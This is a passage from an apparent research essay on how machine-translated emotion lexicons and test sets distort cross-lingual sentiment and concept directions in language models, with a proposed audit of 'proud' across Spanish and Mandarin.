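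The translated versions reuse the English scores. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018) offers the list in over 100 languages, using translations that Google Translate produced in August 2022. The 0.99 therefore measures how well Americans agree about "proud", not how well Javanese speakers agree about its machine translation.

Mohammad justifies the translations by arguing that most emotional associations are stable across languages, but warns that some entries may be wrong or may just be the English word in another script. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2020) adds that cultures can differ in their associations and that the number of errors depends on the language pair. Mohammad also wants to build separate lexicons for Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and German, which suggests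 that translation is not good enough.

The best evidence on how often translated entries are wrong comes from Arabic. For *How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2015), a native speaker checked 300 machine-translated entries from an older NRC list of words labeled positive, negative or neutral. The label was wrong for 35 entries (11.7%). Labels were wrong most often for positive words, with 9 of 100 becoming negative in Arabic and 6 becoming neutral. In about half of the errors, the translation was correct but the Arabic word had a different main sense or different cultural associations. The speaker attributed 23% of the errors to culture, or between 2 and 3% of all entries.

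That error rate is fairly low, but it comes from one speaker and a random sample of general vocabulary. It could easily be higher for emotion and value words. Three labels are also too coarse to show a word becoming somewhat less positive.

Laurent and colleagues cleaned the word lists by deleting any word form that appeared in two languages with opposite scores. This should remove cases like "gift", which means "poison" in German, but it can't detect a Javanese word that appears only once and has the wrong score.

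### Translated test sets

Moral test sets have labels instead of scores, but the labels are carried over in translation in the same way. Xu and colleagues kept the English labels on their machine-translated examples. They note that some cultures understand duty mainly as individual responsibility and others as social obligation, but a translated example about duty has the same label for both.

Translation systems also have more chances to make errors in whole sentences than in single words. *Analysing Mistranslation of Emotions in Multilingual Tweets by Online MT Tools* (2023) found that translation could remove the emotion from a tweet or reverse it, and that common measures of translation quality could miss this. When Mohammad and colleagues added machine-translated English posts to the training data of an Arabic sentiment classifier, its accuracy fell from 62% to 43%.

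Good accuracy on translated text is weak evidence that the translation preserved the meaning, because a classifier can also learn the correct labels for mistranslations. In the same study, the translation system consistently turned an Arabic prayer for God to grant someone victory into "God forsake". English readers marked these posts as negative, but a classifier trained on the translations with the original Arabic labels learned that "God forsake" was positive and classified the posts correctly.

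Models now write many of the test prompts too. Laurent and colleagues had Gemini write their neutral openings in English and translate them. For Javanese, they told it to use the casual speech level, *ngoko*, not the formal *krama*. This kept the prompts consistent, but it excluded from the test the choice between speech levels, which is one of the main ways Javanese speakers show respect.

Their native-speaker check suggests that the judge, GPT-4.1, may have labelled Javanese texts too favourably. The speaker and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 33 texts, and the speaker gave the less favourable label in 23 of them. The speaker labelled seven texts negative that GPT-4.1 had labelled positive, and the reverse happened only once. With a single speaker, we can't tell whether this reflects Javanese usage or one person's taste.

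### Ratings and texts from native speakers

For some languages, researchers don't need a translated list. Hans Stadthagen-González and colleagues had Spanish speakers rate about 14,000 words on a nine-point scale from *infeliz* (unhappy) to *feliz* (happy). According to *Statistical Relationships Between Phonological Form, Emotional Valence and Arousal of Spanish Words*, the standard deviation of the valence ratings averaged 1.27, compared with 1.68 in a similar English collection, so the Spanish raters agreed fairly well. *The bright side of words* has ratings of 9,000 Spanish words for seven positive emotions. A Chinese collection, CVAW, covers 5,512 words, including 89% of the 200 emotion terms that Ries and colleagues studied in Mandarin.

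Native ratings also exist for German and Indonesian. Laurent and colleagues could therefore have built directions for at least three of their eleven languages (German, Chinese and Indonesian) from both native and translated ratings, and measured how much the choice mattered. This experiment would be useful and would take less work than most in the field.

BRIGHTER, which Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues released in 2025, is the largest recent resource for whole texts. Fluent speakers labelled texts in 28 languages, many African or Asian with few other resources, including Hausa, Yoruba and Javanese. It is a much better basis for testing a sentiment or anger direction than translated English posts. But its labels cover only six broad emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust), so it doesn't help test directions for pride or shame.

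### What has to be equal

Native materials can still be hard to compare. The Spanish raters rated words on a scale from "unhappy" to "happy". Mohammad's 2025 instructions defined positive feelings much more broadly, including "superiority". An arrogant person feels superior, so a word for arrogance might score higher under Mohammad's instructions than under the Spanish ones, even if speakers of both languages felt the same about it.

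Cross-cultural psychologists have a framework for this problem, called measurement equivalence. Suppose that a test score has the form:

score = a + b × (the thing being measured) + error

Two language versions have *construct equivalence* if they measure the same thing. They also have *unit equivalence* if a one-point difference means the same amount in both, and *scalar equivalence* if, in addition, a given score means the same level in both. For example, Celsius and kelvin thermometers have the same unit but different zero points, so one can compare how much two rooms warmed up but not the readings themselves. Celsius and Fahrenheit have only construct equivalence, because both measure temperature but their units and zero points differ.

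Different uses of a concept direction need different levels:

| Use | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Comparing cosines or nearest neighbours between languages | Construct |
| Comparing how much steering changed the text in two languages | Construct and unit |
| Comparing average scores of texts in two languages, or using one cut-off for all of them | Construct, unit and zero point |

Comparing directions by cosine requires only construct equivalence because cosine ignores length, but steering depends on length. In Gemma, Laurent and colleagues' pooled direction was about 5,000 long and the Javanese one about 2,000, so at the same α, the pooled direction pushes Javanese text two and a half times as far as the Javanese direction would.

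Most evidence that emotional associations are stable across languages consists of correlations, which can't show that ratings in two languages share the same unit or zero point. If Javanese speakers rated every word 0.15 lower than Americans did, the correlation would still be 1. But a word that Americans rated 0.90 would get 0.75 in Javanese and fall below Laurent and colleagues' cut-off of 0.8.

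The zero point is uncertain even in English. The original NRC-VAD raters compared words in small sets, picking the most and least positive. Mohammad says these scores only order the words, and doesn't claim that the midpoint separates positive words from negative ones. The 2025 raters used a scale with a labelled zero, so the current list combines two kinds of score.

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (Cho, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used NRC-VAD to compare American posts on Twitter/X with Chinese posts on Weibo. Claiming that one platform's posts were more pleasant on average would require scalar equivalence, which English-derived scores can't establish. The result would partly measure how often Weibo users choose words whose translations Americans rate as pleasant.

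### Why back-translation isn't enough

Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the list back into English, works well for catching blunders. For example, Indonesian *berang* means "angry", but Ng and colleagues point out that it means "sea otter" in Malay, a closely related language. If a translator used *berang* for "angry" in a Malay list, the back-translation would expose the mistake.

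Back-translation is much worse at catching a difference in range of meaning, which is how *vergüenza* passed as "shame". If Mandarin speakers used *jiao'ao* for arrogance half the time, a translator who saw the word without context might still write "proud", and the list would pass.

Back-translation is an even weaker check when a machine does it. A system that has learned a wrong pairing may apply it in both directions, returning the original word despite the error. Mohammad also warns that a system may merely respell an English word in another script. That word will translate back perfectly, even if speakers of the language have never used it.

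### Auditing "proud"

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for pride in English, Spanish, Mandarin and a few other languages. They could audit the word list as follows.

The researcher can first look up each word's senses in dictionaries and colexification data. Mandarin *jiao'ao*, Spanish *orgulloso* and English "proud" can all describe arrogance as well as pride, while Mandarin *zihao* is favourable. The researcher therefore has to write down which kind of pride is meant, such as pleasure at something good that you or someone close to you has done.

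The opposite word has to fit the intended sense of *jiao'ao*. "Ashamed" suits the favourable sense, but when *jiao'ao* is a fault, its natural opposite is "modest". Many Chinese people know Mao Zedong's saying that modesty helps people progress and *jiao'ao* makes them fall behind. A *jiao'ao*/modest pair would give a direction with arrogance at one end and modesty at the other, and the modest end might well be the pleasant one.

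The researcher would next look up native speakers' ratings of *orgulloso*, *zihao* and *jiao'ao* in the Spanish and Chinese norms instead of copying the English score for "proud". The average rating can hide disagreement about what a word means. If half of the Spanish raters thought of a proud parent and gave *orgulloso* an 8, and the other half thought of a conceited neighbour and gave it a 3, the average would be 5.5, and the word would look neutral although no rater thought it was. The standard deviation would be 2.5, far above the usual 1.27. Researchers often drop words with a standard deviation above 1.5 as too noisy, but in an audit these are the words to examine. The researcher would then collect new ratings for short phrases that separate the two senses, such as *orgulloso de su hija* (proud of his daughter) and *demasiado orgulloso para pedir ayuda* (too proud to ask for help).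 No published norms seem to rate the senses separately.

The researcher then builds one direction per language, and in Mandarin one for each word. The choice of passages matters here. In all three of Ries and colleagues' models, *jiao'ao* was the nearest neighbour of *zihao*, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.74, so the models seem to treat the two words as nearly interchangeable. But the passages came from people describing their own feelings, and people rarely say they feel arrogant. An audit would also need native passages about other people, including people who are too *jiao'ao* to listen to advice.

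Each direction has to be built twice, using text from different writers, to measure how well it repeats. In an invented example, the cosine between the two builds is 0.90 for *orgulloso de* and 0.80 for each Mandarin word, and the Spanish direction has an observed cosine of 0.68 with *zihao* and 0.42 with *jiao'ao*. Dividing by √(0.90 × 0.80) to correct for imperfect repeatability gives 0.80 and 0.50, so *zihao* is clearly the better match. A comparison with another pleasant emotion would still be needed, because if Spanish "grateful" also reached 0.80 with *zihao*, the match might reflect only shared pleasantness. Said and colleagues measured repeatability for pleased and annoyed messages, but nobody appears to have done so for pride in several languages.

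Leaving out one language at a time shows whether the pooled direction works for speakers whose language was not used to build it. The researcher builds a direction from every language except Mandarin and uses it to rank Mandarin passages that native speakers have labelled *zihao*, *jiao'ao* or neither. If boastful passages rank as high as those about a proud parent, the direction measures high self-regard in general. The researcher then repeats this for Spanish and each of the other languages. This would be a harder test than Scherbakov and colleagues' test, which used only model-written stories.

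In the final step, native speakers would compare steered texts blind, as described earlier, with passages steered towards gratitude as an extra control. They would describe the writer's feeling in their own words, then choose between *zihao*, *jiao'ao* and other terms. No published study seems to have done this for pride. In the closest work, the Javanese speaker labelled texts as positive, negative or neutral, and those labels can't distinguish pride from gratitude.

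My guess is that *zihao* and *orgulloso de* would pass and *jiao'ao* on its own would not. That result would fit the GRID study of pride, which found only limited variation between languages.

### Costs, and when a translated list will do

The rating step takes little work. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) recommends showing people four words at a time and asking which is highest and which is lowest, because those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs. For N words, three answers to each of 2N such sets are enough, so twenty candidate words would take 120 answers per language, which a handful of people could give in an afternoon. More raters would be better for a word whose use varies by region. Since comparisons only give an order, raters should also say whether each word is positive, negative or neither.

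Writing the passages takes far more work. If a stable direction takes 128 passages on each side, as it did for Scherbakov and colleagues, then building it twice takes 512 passages per language, or more than 5,600 for eleven languages. Covering a whole emotion vocabulary takes even more work. Ng and colleagues trained 8 to 18 research assistants to go through dictionaries, which took two to three weeks of full-time work for each language, and then aimed for 2,000 survey responses per language.

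For many languages, a translated list is the only realistic option, and it is often good enough for broad sentiment. In the Arabic check, 85 of 100 positive words were still positive after translation, 9 were negative and 6 were neutral. Of 100 negative words, 92 were still negative, 4 were positive and 4 were neutral. If we score positive words as 1, neutral words as 0 and negative words as −1, the gap between the two lists' average scores shrinks from 2 to 1.64, so a valence direction would keep about 82% of its length. The errors would mostly shorten the direction without changing where it points, unless the affected words had something else in common.

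Translated lists also help in practice. Adding one to Mohammad and colleagues' Arabic classifier raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 63.5%. A list made from Arabic dialect posts raised it to 65.3%, and using both lists raised it to 66.2%. For Finnish, Öhman kept the existing ratings but carefully edited the translations, which takes much less work than collecting new ratings and should remove the worst errors.

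This defence depends on having hundreds of words, so that a few bad ones hardly matter. A pride direction might use only five words for "proud" in each language, and a single bad translation such as *jiao'ao* would then be a fifth of that side of the list. Bad translations distort short lists for particular emotions and values the most, but these lists are also the easiest for native speakers to check.
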